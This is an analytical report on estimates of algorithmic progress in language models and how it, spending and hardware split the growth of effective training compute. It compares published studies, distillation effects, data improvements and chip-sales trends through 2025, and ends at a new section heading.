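| Estimate | Data | Yearly reduction in compute | Range or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image classifiers at AlexNet's accuracy, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | – |
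| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× (95%) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Prices of open-weight models, 2024–2025 | about 3× | – |
| Mertens and colleagues, shared progress | 809 language models, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main method | Most capable models on a combined scale | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least compute | Ten bands of capability on the same scale | 10× | 2–400× |
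| Scher, median | Several levels of a benchmark index, 2023–2025 | 16× | – |
| Scher, weighted average | The same | about 60× | – |
| Anson Ho's best guess | Judgement based on earlier estimates | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### The same compute, five years apart

Two OpenAI models illustrate the size of the gain. GPT-3, released in 2020, and gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model released in August 2025, used about the same amount of training compute. But gpt-oss-20b does far better on MMLU, an older and easier version of the exam that Mertens and colleagues used.

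To convert the better score into compute, Epoch AI used the trend in MMLU scores against pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models to estimate how much compute a model would ordinarily need to match gpt-oss-20b's score. Dividing that by the compute gpt-oss-20b used gives the total reduction, which works out to about 2× to 5× a year over the time between the models.

Over 5.2 years, an efficiency gain of 2× a year compounds to about 37×, and a gain of 5× a year to about 4,300×. GPT-3 used 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so matching gpt-oss-20b with GPT-3's algorithms and data would have taken between about 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The lower figure is roughly half of GPT-4's estimated training compute, and the upper one exceeds that of any known training run.

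The estimate may be too low because the GPT models used to relate compute to scores also benefited from better methods, so the calculation credits compute with too much of their progress. It may also be too high, since gpt-oss-20b works through a problem before it answers, which uses extra compute that the comparison ignores. In addition, by 2025 OpenAI had much larger models whose output it could have used to train a small one. The example is good evidence that large savings are real, but it doesn't establish how fast they arrived.

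### Why the estimates disagree

**Few models have known compute.** The data consist largely of open models and rough estimates. Ho and colleagues started their 2024 study with more than 400 models and could use about 60% of them. In 2025, the crucial value of *k* was based on twelve models from one company. Tracking the least compute is especially sensitive to errors because it selects the models with the lowest compute estimates, which may be too low.

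**Developers differ in skill**, but most of the statistical models treat them as equally good at any given date. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers, and Microsoft about 60 times as efficiently. At the developers' shared rate of improvement, 3.5× a year, a 60-fold advantage equals more than three years of progress. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

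These differences can bias an estimate in either direction. If the best developers also have the most compute, an estimate that ignores skill will overstate the effect of compute and understate progress in methods. If weaker developers use extra compute to make up for poor methods, it will understate the effect of compute and overstate progress in methods. According to the February essay, the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that the growth rate in the 2024 study could be as much as nine times too high for this reason. Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between companies and still find progress of about 3.5× a year. This makes an error of that size less likely for recent years, although their model assumes that each company's advantage stays constant.

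**Developers train for the tests.** If a developer chooses training data that resemble a benchmark, the model's score rises more than its general ability, and the compute needed for that score seems to fall faster than it otherwise would. Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that this happens in mathematics. Shared progress was faster there than on the general exam, and efficiency among models from the same company varied 186-fold in mathematics, compared with 41-fold on the exam. The essay concludes that targeted training is a reason for some scepticism about the fastest estimates, but not a great deal, because newer models also improve on other tasks.

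**Small models learn from large ones.** In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capability of Google's language model BERT with 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of about 33×, counting only DistilBERT's own training. But DistilBERT couldn't have been trained without BERT, and training both took 103% of BERT's compute.

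Training on synthetic text written by a larger model has a similar effect. This may explain part of Microsoft's high efficiency in the study by Mertens and colleagues, since the company's small Phi models relied heavily on such text. Distillation reduces the compute needed to train the second model, but it is a misleading measure of better methods because the data exclude the compute used for the teacher model.

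Ho and colleagues (2025) left out models they knew to be distilled. Including them lowered the main estimate only from 6× to about 5×. But this comparison may not capture the full effect of distillation, because developers often don't disclose it and many of the remaining models probably trained on some synthetic text.

**Post-training gains are hard to measure.** The 2024 study measured only how well models predict text, so its estimate omits improvements from post-training and understates total progress. The February essay lists gains of 5× to 30× for individual post-training techniques, and about 10× for the first reasoning models on some science and mathematics benchmarks.

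Studies that use benchmark scores include gains from post-training, but their compute figures often cover only pre-training. This omission mattered little when post-training used about a hundredth as much compute as pre-training. For a model like Grok 4, which relies heavily on reinforcement learning, it could make training methods look much more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the apparent saving in training compute has only moved to when the model is used.

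Experiments avoid many of these problems by training models with and without a particular innovation, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did at small scale. Observational estimates are still the main evidence for the yearly rate of progress across the field.

### Catching up and moving the frontier

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. One rate, catch-up progress, is how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls. Anyone can observe it if the compute figures are right.

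Progress at the frontier concerns capabilities that nobody had last year. Suppose a developer sets a new record this year with 10²⁶ FLOP. If last year's methods would have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to reach the same record, frontier progress is 3×. Researchers have to infer this number, because developers don't spend several times the cost of a record run to test outdated methods.

The two rates would be equal if new methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale and nobody learned from anyone else's models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the assumption about scale among the weaknesses of current estimates. The second condition clearly doesn't hold, because a developer who is catching up can distil the leader's model, copy published methods and avoid the leader's mistakes. Distillation helps much less with surpassing the best existing model. The outputs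 of the largest existing model, trained with say 10²⁵ FLOP, can help a smaller model come close to it, but they don't by themselves give a new 10²⁵ FLOP model capabilities that no existing model has.

Data from Mertens and colleagues allow a comparison of both kinds of progress. To see how quickly developers caught up, they tracked the smallest model that could reach a modest MMLU-Pro score, which a model had first passed by January 2023. The compute needed for this score fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. The data end in March 2025, so these reductions took at most about 2.2 years, or at least about 6× and 60× a year, respectively. Shared progress over the same period was about 3.5× a year. Scher's 60× can therefore be a fair estimate of how fast the minimum compute for an old capability falls, even if methods in general improved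 far more slowly.

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance at the frontier to compute. This may exaggerate its role, because they put the rise in the top model's compute between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5 at nearly 5,000-fold. Epoch AI's estimates for the same two models, 8.4 × 10²³ and 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, imply a rise of only 250-fold. Even a 250-fold rise is much larger than the 7.5-fold gain from shared progress.

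The useful rate depends on the purpose. A government that requires permission for training runs above a certain size needs the catch-up rate, because that rate determines how soon a model with a dangerous capability can be trained in a run below the limit. *The Closing Window* uses its range of 3× to 60× for this purpose.

The three-way split needs the frontier rate because it divides up the growth of effective compute in the largest training runs. A catch-up rate would credit algorithms with savings that mostly help smaller models. Some authors are cautious here. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, cites an estimate of 6× a year for algorithms and 4× for training compute, which multiply to 24×, but adopts a "conservative" 10× for effective compute. With compute growing 4×, that leaves only 2.5× for algorithms.

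The 6× a year from 2025 is the published estimate closest to a frontier rate, because it follows the most capable models and excludes those known to be distilled. The 2.7× from 2024 covers a longer period but only pre-training, and the 3.5× from Mertens and colleagues describes the average developer. These estimates make 3× to 6× a year a reasonable range for the split. The evidence is also compatible with 2× or 10×, and the choice of rate matters more over longer periods. Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that their rate implies a 22,000-fold saving between 2014 and 2023, but no comparison in their data showed a gain as large as 10,000×.

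## Are algorithmic gains independent of spending and scale?

Growth in effective compute is growth in training compute multiplied by growth in algorithmic efficiency. Using this product to forecast also assumes that better methods would have improved efficiency just as much if developers had spent less. This is true only if an innovation saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, and if finding it doesn't depend on the size of the budget.

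Measured algorithmic progress seems suspiciously fast. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later. If efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Yet both are Transformers, the design behind most current language models, and their algorithms don't look that different. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gap comes from better data and from innovations that save more compute at larger scales.

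### Two curves with different slopes

A scaling curve shows how a model's loss falls as training compute rises. If we subtract the loss that no amount of compute would remove, the curve is roughly a straight line on logarithmic scales. Some innovations shift the line without changing its slope, so they save the same proportion of compute at every scale. Others make the line steeper, so the proportion saved grows with compute.

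Suppose an old method halves the remaining loss whenever compute rises 1,000-fold, while a new one needs only a 100-fold rise. The two perform equally well at 10¹⁸ FLOP. To halve the loss from there, the new method needs 10²⁰ FLOP and the old one 10²¹, a saving of 10×. To halve it again, the new method needs 10²² FLOP and the old one 10²⁴, a saving of 100×.

The new method is a scale-dependent innovation. In this example, nobody improved it between the two runs, but an analyst who compared each run with the old method would still find that algorithmic efficiency had grown tenfold. The whole increase would come from the larger budget.

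### The Transformer and Chinchilla

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tests for this effect in language models. Gundlach and his co-authors first ran ablation experiments, removing innovations from a small modern Transformer and measuring how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Each innovation they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 4, and most reduced it by much less.

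The savings from individual changes also didn't multiply. Multiplying the savings measured for each change between an early Transformer and a modern one gives 3.55×, but reversing all the changes at once increased the compute needed by a factor of only 1.33. This is probably because developers adapted the parts of each design to one another, so replacing a single part does disproportionate harm.

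The next experiments compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. In the first version of the paper, from November 2025, an LSTM needed 6.3× as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 26× as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶. The remaining loss was proportional to compute raised to the power –0.093 for Transformers and –0.067 for LSTMs. These exponents imply that the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. Improvements made to Transformers after 2017 hardly changed their exponent.

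The other large scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistaken rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI advised putting most of any extra compute into size. By their rule, a developer with 1,000 times the compute would use about 155 times the parameters and 6.5 times the text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that the two should grow equally, by about 32 times each for the same increase in compute.

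The old rule wasted little compute in small runs but much more in large ones. According to a formula in the Gundlach paper, following it took about 1.2 times as much compute as necessary at 10²⁰ FLOP and about 7 times as much at 10²³. The formula comes from published scaling laws, and Gundlach and his co-authors didn't test the change from the old rule experimentally.

The first version estimated a total gain of 21,400× over LSTMs, extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2025. The switch to Transformers accounts for 846× and the Chinchilla correction for nearly 10×. Together they make up 91% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

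For a comparison with the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues had estimated, Gundlach and his co-authors also calculated the gain from 2012 to 2023. The total was much lower in their revision of November 2026:

| | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over an LSTM at the lower level of performance | 6.3× | 7.9× |
| Total gain by 2023 | 6,930× | 3,360× |
| Yearly gain, 2012–2023 | 2.23× | about 2.1× |
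| Factor left unexplained | 3.2× | 6.5× |

The unexplained factor could come from better data or from a long tail of small innovations.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stop below 10¹⁷ FLOP, while the largest claims concern runs of about 10²³. Epoch AI objects that the paper extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, and that the difference in slope might change over that range.

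A sensitivity test in the revision shows that the estimated total gain depends heavily on the slopes of the curves. If the gap between the two exponents is 25% smaller or larger, and the curves still fit the measurements at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain by 2023 ranges from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. The Transformer and Chinchilla account for most of the gain across this range, so that finding is better supported than the estimate of the total.

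Poor tuning could also have exaggerated the gap. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale Transformers, but Gundlach and his co-authors found very little literature on scaling LSTMs, and better settings might make LSTMs look more efficient. A larger test would help, since the final experiments took three days on eight V100s, a chip from 2017. A test with a thousand times as much compute would still need less than training GPT-3 did.

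The paper may also understate scale-dependence. It treats mixture of experts, which sends each token through only part of the network, as a constant gain of at most 2×. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites estimates of 7× at 10²² FLOP from one study and 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP from another. The estimates differ, but in both studies the gain grows with compute. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, because a model gets no reward to learn from on problems it never solves. Epoch AI cites a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms changed the slope of the training curves. According to Forethought, though, no study yet gives the saving for reinforcement learning as a clean function of compute, as the Gundlach paper does for pre-training.

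Some progress doesn't fit this explanation. Epoch AI pointed out in February 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Scale-dependent innovations can't produce larger savings if the scale stays the same, so better data is a more plausible cause.

There is also disagreement about how badly scale-dependence distorts the older statistical estimates. A commenter in an online discussion of the paper noted that the data used by Ho and colleagues include Transformers of many sizes and dates, so if newer ones did no better than older ones with the same compute, the statistical model should show no gain from new methods. This is right in principle, but it is hard to apply because newer methods and larger budgets tend to appear together.

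### Progress at a fixed scale

One way to remove the effect of growing budgets is to measure how much methods have improved for a run of constant size. Forethought reports that the first version's gain of 21,400× shrinks to 155× if compute stays at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Forethought spreads this smaller gain over 2017 to 2025, which gives about 1.9× a year, while Gundlach spreads it over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58×. Both rates make progress look steadier than it was, because almost all of the gain came from one change, the switch to Transformers.

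The NanoGPT speedrun, a programming competition, provides separate evidence. Contestants try to train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a fixed loss as fast as possible, using fixed data and eight H100s. They must publish their methods, so analysts can see where the savings came from. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026) estimates that the FLOP required had fallen about 30-fold since 2019, or 1.6× a year.

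This is close to his paper's 1.58×, but partly by luck. For 2019 to 2023 alone, the paper's method predicts a gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Gundlach suspects that contestants over-optimised for the benchmark and that some of their tricks wouldn't work in larger models. He also suspects that his paper missed some real innovations.

The speedrun holds the data constant. When Gundlach added a rough allowance for better data and better use of it, the total rose to about 300×, or 2.2× a year. He based this allowance mostly on anecdotal information about how OpenAI trained GPT-2.

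### Better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren (2025) argues from experience in the field that data should be a separate term. His main example is Qwen3, whose architecture and training setup are almost the same as those of Meta's older Llama 2. Qwen3 performs far better, which he attributes to a larger dataset with a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Llama 2 learned mostly from ordinary web pages.

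Beren admits that he has little detailed evidence and proposes an experiment that would combine old and new training methods with old and new data. Dwarkesh reports a version of this experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. It used a published model recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run, and scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

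| | Reduction in compute, 2019–2025 | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Newer data | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Newer model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| The two multiplied | 44× | 1.9× |
| Both changed together | about 15× | 1.57× |

Data contributed more than three times as much as model recipes. Here too, the separate savings can't simply be multiplied, because the combined saving is only about a third of their product. For the benchmark scores themselves, though, adding a data effect to a model effect explained 88% of the variation.

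The result may not hold for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered text, whereas a large model can use almost anything. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering helps less as compute grows, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter. Some data gains may therefore shrink with scale, unlike the Transformer's gains, which grew. The experiment also left out synthetic and expert-written data, which are central to Beren's argument.

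Gundlach is less convinced that text quality matters so much. OpenAI trained GPT-2 by going over a small dataset many times. Using a larger dataset once would have saved much of the compute, even if the text had been no better. He guesses that quality alone, at a fixed amount of data, gave a 2× to 4× gain. He thinks the case for data is stronger on specialised tests, such as advanced mathematics.

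Good data also costs money. Beren puts the revenue of Scale AI and Surge AI, two companies that supply training data, at around $1 billion each, mostly from large AI developers. Developers also pay for reinforcement-learning environments, such as replicas of well-known websites used to train models. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions on data. The narrow definition of training spending excludes all of this, so the resulting gains are counted as free improvements in algorithmic efficiency.

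Synthetic data hides compute in a similar way. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. Suppose a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens, and a developer trains a 7-billion-parameter model on them. Generating the tokens takes 2 × 10²³ FLOP, almost five times as much as training the small model on them. The usual accounts leave out both this compute and the compute used to train the large model.

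### Research compute

Most new ideas don't work, and finding the ones that do takes experiments. The Chinchilla correction required a series of expensive training runs at different sizes. Small experiments would have been cheaper, but they can give misleading results. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, has said that many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small experiments can also miss ideas that help only larger models. Training GPT-2 to reason at length would probably have been a waste of time, but the same approach became important for much larger models.

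More research compute therefore lets a laboratory try more ideas and test each one at a scale closer to that of the final run. Forethought adds that larger experiments make scale-dependent innovations easier to recognise. A promising method may save so little compute at small scale that it loses to an older one that researchers have tuned for years, but at large scale even a poor implementation of it can win. For example, if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, a badly built one might still have been 100 times as efficient as an LSTM.

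This means that the split between the factors depends on how spending is defined. If spending covers only the final training run, the cost of experiments is left out, and the innovations they produce seem independent of spending. If it covers all research compute, experiments count as spending, but the resulting innovations still count as better algorithms. The difference is large, since final runs made up only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. Under either definition, cutting research spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too.

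It is unclear how much algorithmic gains depend on spending and scale. In some models of AI research, research effort is the only input to algorithmic progress, while others also include compute for experiments. Epoch AI knows of none that also accounts for gains just from using existing methods in larger runs.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, proposes sorting the gains differently. Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, divides them into five categories:

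| Category | Examples | Effect, as Byrnes estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Optimisers, mixture of experts | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla |
| Longer texts | Ways to use less memory per token | Important, but unquantified |
| Optimisation for particular hardware | Faster code, lower precision | Perhaps 20× over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
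| Data | Expert examples, synthetic text, filtering | Important, but mostly unquantified |
| New abilities | Reinforcement learning, images, tools | Not really measurable as efficiency |

A gain of 10× since 2018 is only about 30% a year. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about 4× a year, which would compound to 16,000× over seven years. Byrnes finds this implausible and suspects that Amodei counts some gains twice.

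Suppose a developer buys more chips, and congestion between them reduces utilisation from 60% to 40%. Engineers then rewrite the software and get it back to 60%. If the developer records this as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at 60% utilisation, it counts the same 1.5× twice. Lower-precision arithmetic can cause the same error when a new chip supports it and engineers make it work for training.

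Commenters disagreed with several parts of this scheme. One pointed out that Amodei had described the current rate, and that the rate could have been lower in earlier years. Byrnes reworded the passage but still thought the claim implied at least 3,000× over seven years. Another commenter listed more than a dozen innovations in recent Chinese models that the Gundlach paper hadn't tested. A co-author replied that these came after the period the paper studied, which ends in 2023. The paper therefore can't show that progress since then has been slow.

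The same critic gave evidence that supports Byrnes's argument about double-counting. Utilisation in well-documented large runs has stayed between 30% and 55% since 2019. Much of the engineering work has gone into keeping utilisation steady as clusters grew, and the growth of training compute already includes the benefit of that work.

Byrnes's last category is harder to defend. As one reply noted, if reinforcement learning lets a small model match a larger one trained without it, researchers can express the gain as compute saved. Data is also hard to separate from algorithms, because programs filter web text and generate synthetic examples, and improving those programs can improve the data.

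Byrnes checks his scheme against nanochat, a small model by the researcher Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of benchmarks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that 6× of this came from hardware, 5× from learning algorithms, 2.5× from optimisation and 8× from data. These factors multiply to 600, but he chose them to be plausible and didn't measure them.

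A similar calculation by Gundlach shows how easily a gain can be assigned to a different category. Karpathy reproduced the largest GPT-2 for $672 in 2024, while the original cost up to $50,000. Gundlach attributes about 10× of the fall in cost to hardware and 3× to using fewer FLOP, which leaves roughly 2.25× for better software and utilisation. His hardware factor uses a peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100, about twice the chip's ordinary 16-bit peak. With the 16-bit figure, the hardware factor is only about 5.5×, and the factor left for software and utilisation roughly doubles.

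### If one factor stopped growing

The three-way split still works as a description of the past despite these problems, provided that the analyst states which old method is the baseline and counts each gain once. The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* imagines developers who train ever larger Transformers with mixture of experts and never change their methods. Their algorithmic efficiency relative to LSTMs grows 63% a year as compute grows, but their efficiency relative to ordinary Transformers doesn't grow at all, because the paper assumes a constant 2× gain over them.

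The split is much less useful for predicting what would happen if one factor stopped growing. Suppose training compute stops growing for five years. At the paper's original rate of 2.23× a year, algorithmic efficiency still rises 55-fold. At the 1.58× that Gundlach calculates for runs of fixed size, it rises only tenfold. Even this could be too high, because the past rate includes the invention of the Transformer, and there may not be another gain of that size to find. If research compute stopped growing as well, new methods would probably become harder to find.

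The true rate could also be higher. Forethought argues that each level of compute makes a different set of innovations worthwhile, so gains at 10¹⁸ FLOP are weak evidence about what researchers could find at 10²⁷. Improvements in data might also continue without larger training runs.

The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit the size of training runs. One argument for also restricting algorithmic research is that developers could progress quickly while staying below the limit. Forethought concludes that the scale-dependence of algorithmic gains weakens this argument, because developers below the limit would miss the largest gains. That conclusion is more likely to hold for developers who rely on pre-training than for those who can distil an existing larger model.

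## Which of the three has grown fastest, and what changed after 2020?

Since 2020, spending on the largest training runs has grown much faster than the computation each dollar buys. Algorithms may have improved faster still, but their plausible rates of improvement range from slower to faster than the growth in spending. Hardware seems to have contributed more before 2020 than it has since.

### Spending and hardware since 2020

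The rates on Epoch AI's dashboard, 5× a year for training compute and 3.5× for training costs, leave 1.43× for FLOP per dollar. The growth shares are then:

spending: log 3.5 ÷ log 5 = 78%

hardware: log 1.43 ÷ log 5 = 22%

The match with the 1.49× that Epoch AI measured from chip sales is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the gain behind that figure came from chips bought after mid-2024, but 56 of the 59 models in the training-cost table came out before then.

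Another check is to compare individual models. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold and estimated cost rose 250-fold, so each dollar bought about 6.5 times as much computation. That is 1.44× a year over five years, and it puts spending's share at 75%. Grok 4 may have cost about $250 million when estimated on the same basis as older models, which would lower the share to 65%.

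Spending's share also depends on how fast compute grew. If spending grew 3.5× a year, its share would be 90% with compute growing 4× a year and 70% with compute growing 6×, the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval. Estimated directly, hardware's share of a fivefold annual increase in compute would be 16% to 25%, based on growth of 1.3× to 1.5× a year in computation per dollar. In all these cases, spending contributes much more than hardware.

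### Adding algorithms

The total is now effective compute, so every share from the two-way split shrinks. How much it shrinks depends on the rate of algorithmic progress:

| Yearly gain from algorithms and data | Yearly growth in effective compute | Spending's share | Hardware's share | Algorithms' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2× | 11× | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| 3× | 15× | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| 3.5× | 17.5× | 44% | 12% | 44% |
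| 6× | 30× | 37% | 10% | 53% |
| 10× | 50× | 32% | 9% | 59% |

Hardware has grown slowest in every row. Algorithms would be slowest only if they improved by less than 1.43× a year, and even the estimates for training runs of a fixed, small size are slightly higher, at about 1.6×. A narrow enough definition of algorithmic progress could reverse that order. In the experiment that Dwarkesh reported, newer model recipes reduced the compute needed by only 1.24× a year when the data stayed the same.

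Spending has grown 3.5× a year, so algorithms have grown faster only if their rate is higher than that. A range of 3× to 6× a year seems reasonable for algorithmic progress at the frontier, so either could be first. Spending is first under Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of 2.7×, and algorithms are first under their 2025 estimate of 6×. The two are tied under Mertens and colleagues' estimate of about 3.5× for shared progress.

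The break-even point is also uncertain, because it depends on growth in spending on large language models, which has been somewhere between 3× and 4× a year. The midpoint of the range for algorithms on a logarithmic scale, about 4.2× a year, is slightly above the break-even point, but the difference is too small to mean much. Above 5× a year, algorithms contribute more than spending and hardware combined.

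### Before and after 2020

Cottier and colleagues estimate that spending on frontier models has grown 2.4× a year since 2016. Training compute for similar models has grown about 4.2× a year since 2018. At these rates, spending accounts for about 60% of the growth in compute, compared with 78% in the split since 2020.

The two periods overlap, though. The 2016 estimate runs to the end of 2023, so four of its years belong to the later period as well, and it can't show what happened before 2020 on its own. Epoch AI's table lists both compute and cost for each of its 59 models, which makes it possible to fit separate trends to the two periods:

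| Models | Number | Training compute | Spending | FLOP per dollar | Spending's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, September 2016 to 2019 | 21 | 4.1× | 1.8× | 2.2× | 43% |
| The same, without two AlphaGo systems | 19 | 3.9× | 2.3× | 1.7× | 62% |
| All, 2020 to July 2025 | 38 | 5.1× | 4.6× | 1.1× | 94% |
| Language models, 2020 to July 2025 | 33 | 4.7× | 4.0× | 1.2× | 90% |
| The same, without LUKE and FLAN | 31 | 4.6× | 3.6× | 1.3× | 84% |

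The second and last rows leave out entries whose compute and cost figures seem to cover different work. AlphaGo Zero is listed at $600,000 for 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 39 times as much per operation as an image classifier from three months earlier. The compute figure appears to exclude the games AlphaGo Zero played against itself, while the cost probably includes the chips used for those games. AlphaGo Master has a similar mismatch.

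LUKE and FLAN, a 2021 language model from Google, have the opposite problem. By the listed figures, FLAN's developers got 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar, ten times as much as xAI got for Grok 4 almost four years later. FLAN was made by training an existing model further, so its listed cost may cover only that further training. Dropping these two entries brings spending growth since 2020 down to 3.6×, almost exactly the dashboard's rate.

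Spending's share is higher after 2020 whichever rows are compared. Compute growth changed much less, from about 4× a year to between 4.6× and 5.1×. Developers seem to have spent more partly to make up for slower gains in FLOP per dollar.

It is hard to say how much the pattern changed because the early data are poor. The first period lasts a little over three years, and ten of its 21 models came out in the second half of 2019. A simple 90% interval for annual spending growth in that period runs from a slight decline to 3.5×. Spending's share therefore probably increased, but the data do not firmly establish this.

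If algorithms improve at a constant 2.7× a year, the rates for the longer period give spending 36% of the growth in effective compute, hardware 23% and algorithms 41%. The rates since 2020 give 48%, 14% and 38%. Most of the change is a shift from hardware to spending. The estimates are too uncertain to show whether algorithmic progress itself sped up after 2020.

### Why the measured parts fall short

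Over the longer period, compute grew faster than the separately measured growth rates of spending and hardware price-performance imply. If spending grew 2.4× a year and hardware price-performance 1.4×, compute should have grown about 3.4× a year, but it grew about 4.2×. Over seven years, that gap compounds to a factor of nearly five.

Sampling error could account for most of the difference. Spending growth of 2.9× a year, the top of its 90% interval, is unlikely but plausible, and would make the product 4.1×.

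Differences between the samples for compute and spending explain little of the gap between growth in FLOP per dollar and hardware improvement. In the 51 models that Epoch AI's table lists up to the end of 2023, compute grew 4.4× a year and spending 2.4×. FLOP per dollar therefore grew about 1.8× a year in the same models, still well above the measured rate for hardware.

Bad entries affect the estimates more. Without the two AlphaGo systems, spending growth among these models rises to 2.7× a year and growth in FLOP per dollar falls to 1.6×. When Cottier and colleagues left out models trained on Google's chips, whose prices are estimated, spending growth rose to 3.0×. Combined with 1.4× growth in FLOP per dollar, that gives 4.2× growth in compute. The two corrections overlap because DeepMind trained the AlphaGo systems on Google's chips.

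Lower precision could also explain the missing factor of five. Cottier and colleagues note in a footnote that the hardware trend in their cost model, about 1.38× a year, is for 32-bit arithmetic and leaves out the one-time gains from shorter number formats and from circuits built for those formats. Pilz and colleagues put the gain from low-precision formats at up to a factor of ten, which would more than cover the gap.

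The timing also fits, because Tensor Cores arrived in 2017 and the move to 16-bit training followed. A one-time jump near the start of the period would explain why Epoch AI found faster growth in chip performance when it measured from 2017 instead of 2018. It would also help explain why hardware's share was larger before 2020.

Rising utilisation may also have helped. Epoch AI roughly estimates that it rose 1.1× a year, which would account for about 7% of the growth in training compute, with an interval from zero to 12%. Peak price-performance does not include this gain. Multiplying 2.7× for spending, 1.4× for chips and 1.1× for utilisation gives annual growth of 4.2×, without an extra allowance for lower precision.

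There are more than enough explanations for the gap, and the data can't show how much each contributed. For the longer period, it is safer to attribute the remaining 40% of compute growth to everything that increased compute per dollar, not just to better chips.

After 2020 the error reverses, and measured growth is too low. Among language models in Epoch AI's table, FLOP per dollar grew only 1.2× to 1.3× a year, less than most estimates for the chips themselves. One likely reason is that almost all these models came out before Blackwell chips ended a period of nearly flat price-performance. The rental-style price of Grok 4 also lowers the measured rate slightly.

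### Did the pattern change again after 2023?

Chip sales allow a similar split for the whole industry. Epoch AI publishes spending on each type of chip by quarter, in constant 2025 dollars. The totals are about $39 billion in 2023, $120 billion in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025. Combining them with the yearly gains in performance per dollar gives:

| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI chips | 3.1× | 1.6× |
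| Performance per dollar | 1.23× | 1.91× |
| Total performance of chips sold | 3.8× | 3.1× |
| Spending's share of the growth | 85% | 43% |

In 2025, more compute per dollar contributed more to the growth than higher spending did. This was a large change from 2024, and almost all of it came from the switch to Blackwell chips.

These figures include chips for serving users and for every other kind of AI work, so they are not shares of training compute. Chips also take time to install, so those that companies bought in 2025 would mostly have affected training runs in 2026, for which there are no public costs. If frontier developers paid purchase prices, hardware's share of training compute growth probably rose that year.

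Developers who rented chips could have seen the opposite. If one of them tripled its training compute on the same type of chip while rents rose 38%, spending would account for 129% of the growth in compute and hardware for minus 29%, because each dollar bought less compute than before. Two developers with equally large training runs could therefore report quite different splits between spending and hardware for 2026.

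The balance between compute and algorithms may have shifted as well. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while models without reasoning have improved by 6 points a year. The largest known training run has not grown since July 2025.

If no larger training run has taken place, algorithms and data account for all the growth in effective compute at the frontier since then. Developers disclose so little that this condition is very uncertain. Reasoning models also do more computation for each answer, which raises benchmark scores but isn't one of the three factors. Algorithms' share has probably risen since 2024, but nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

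Growth in the industry's capacity has slowed too, though it remains fast. According to Epoch AI, the computing power added each quarter has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024, down from roughly 6× in 2023.

### What forecasters expected

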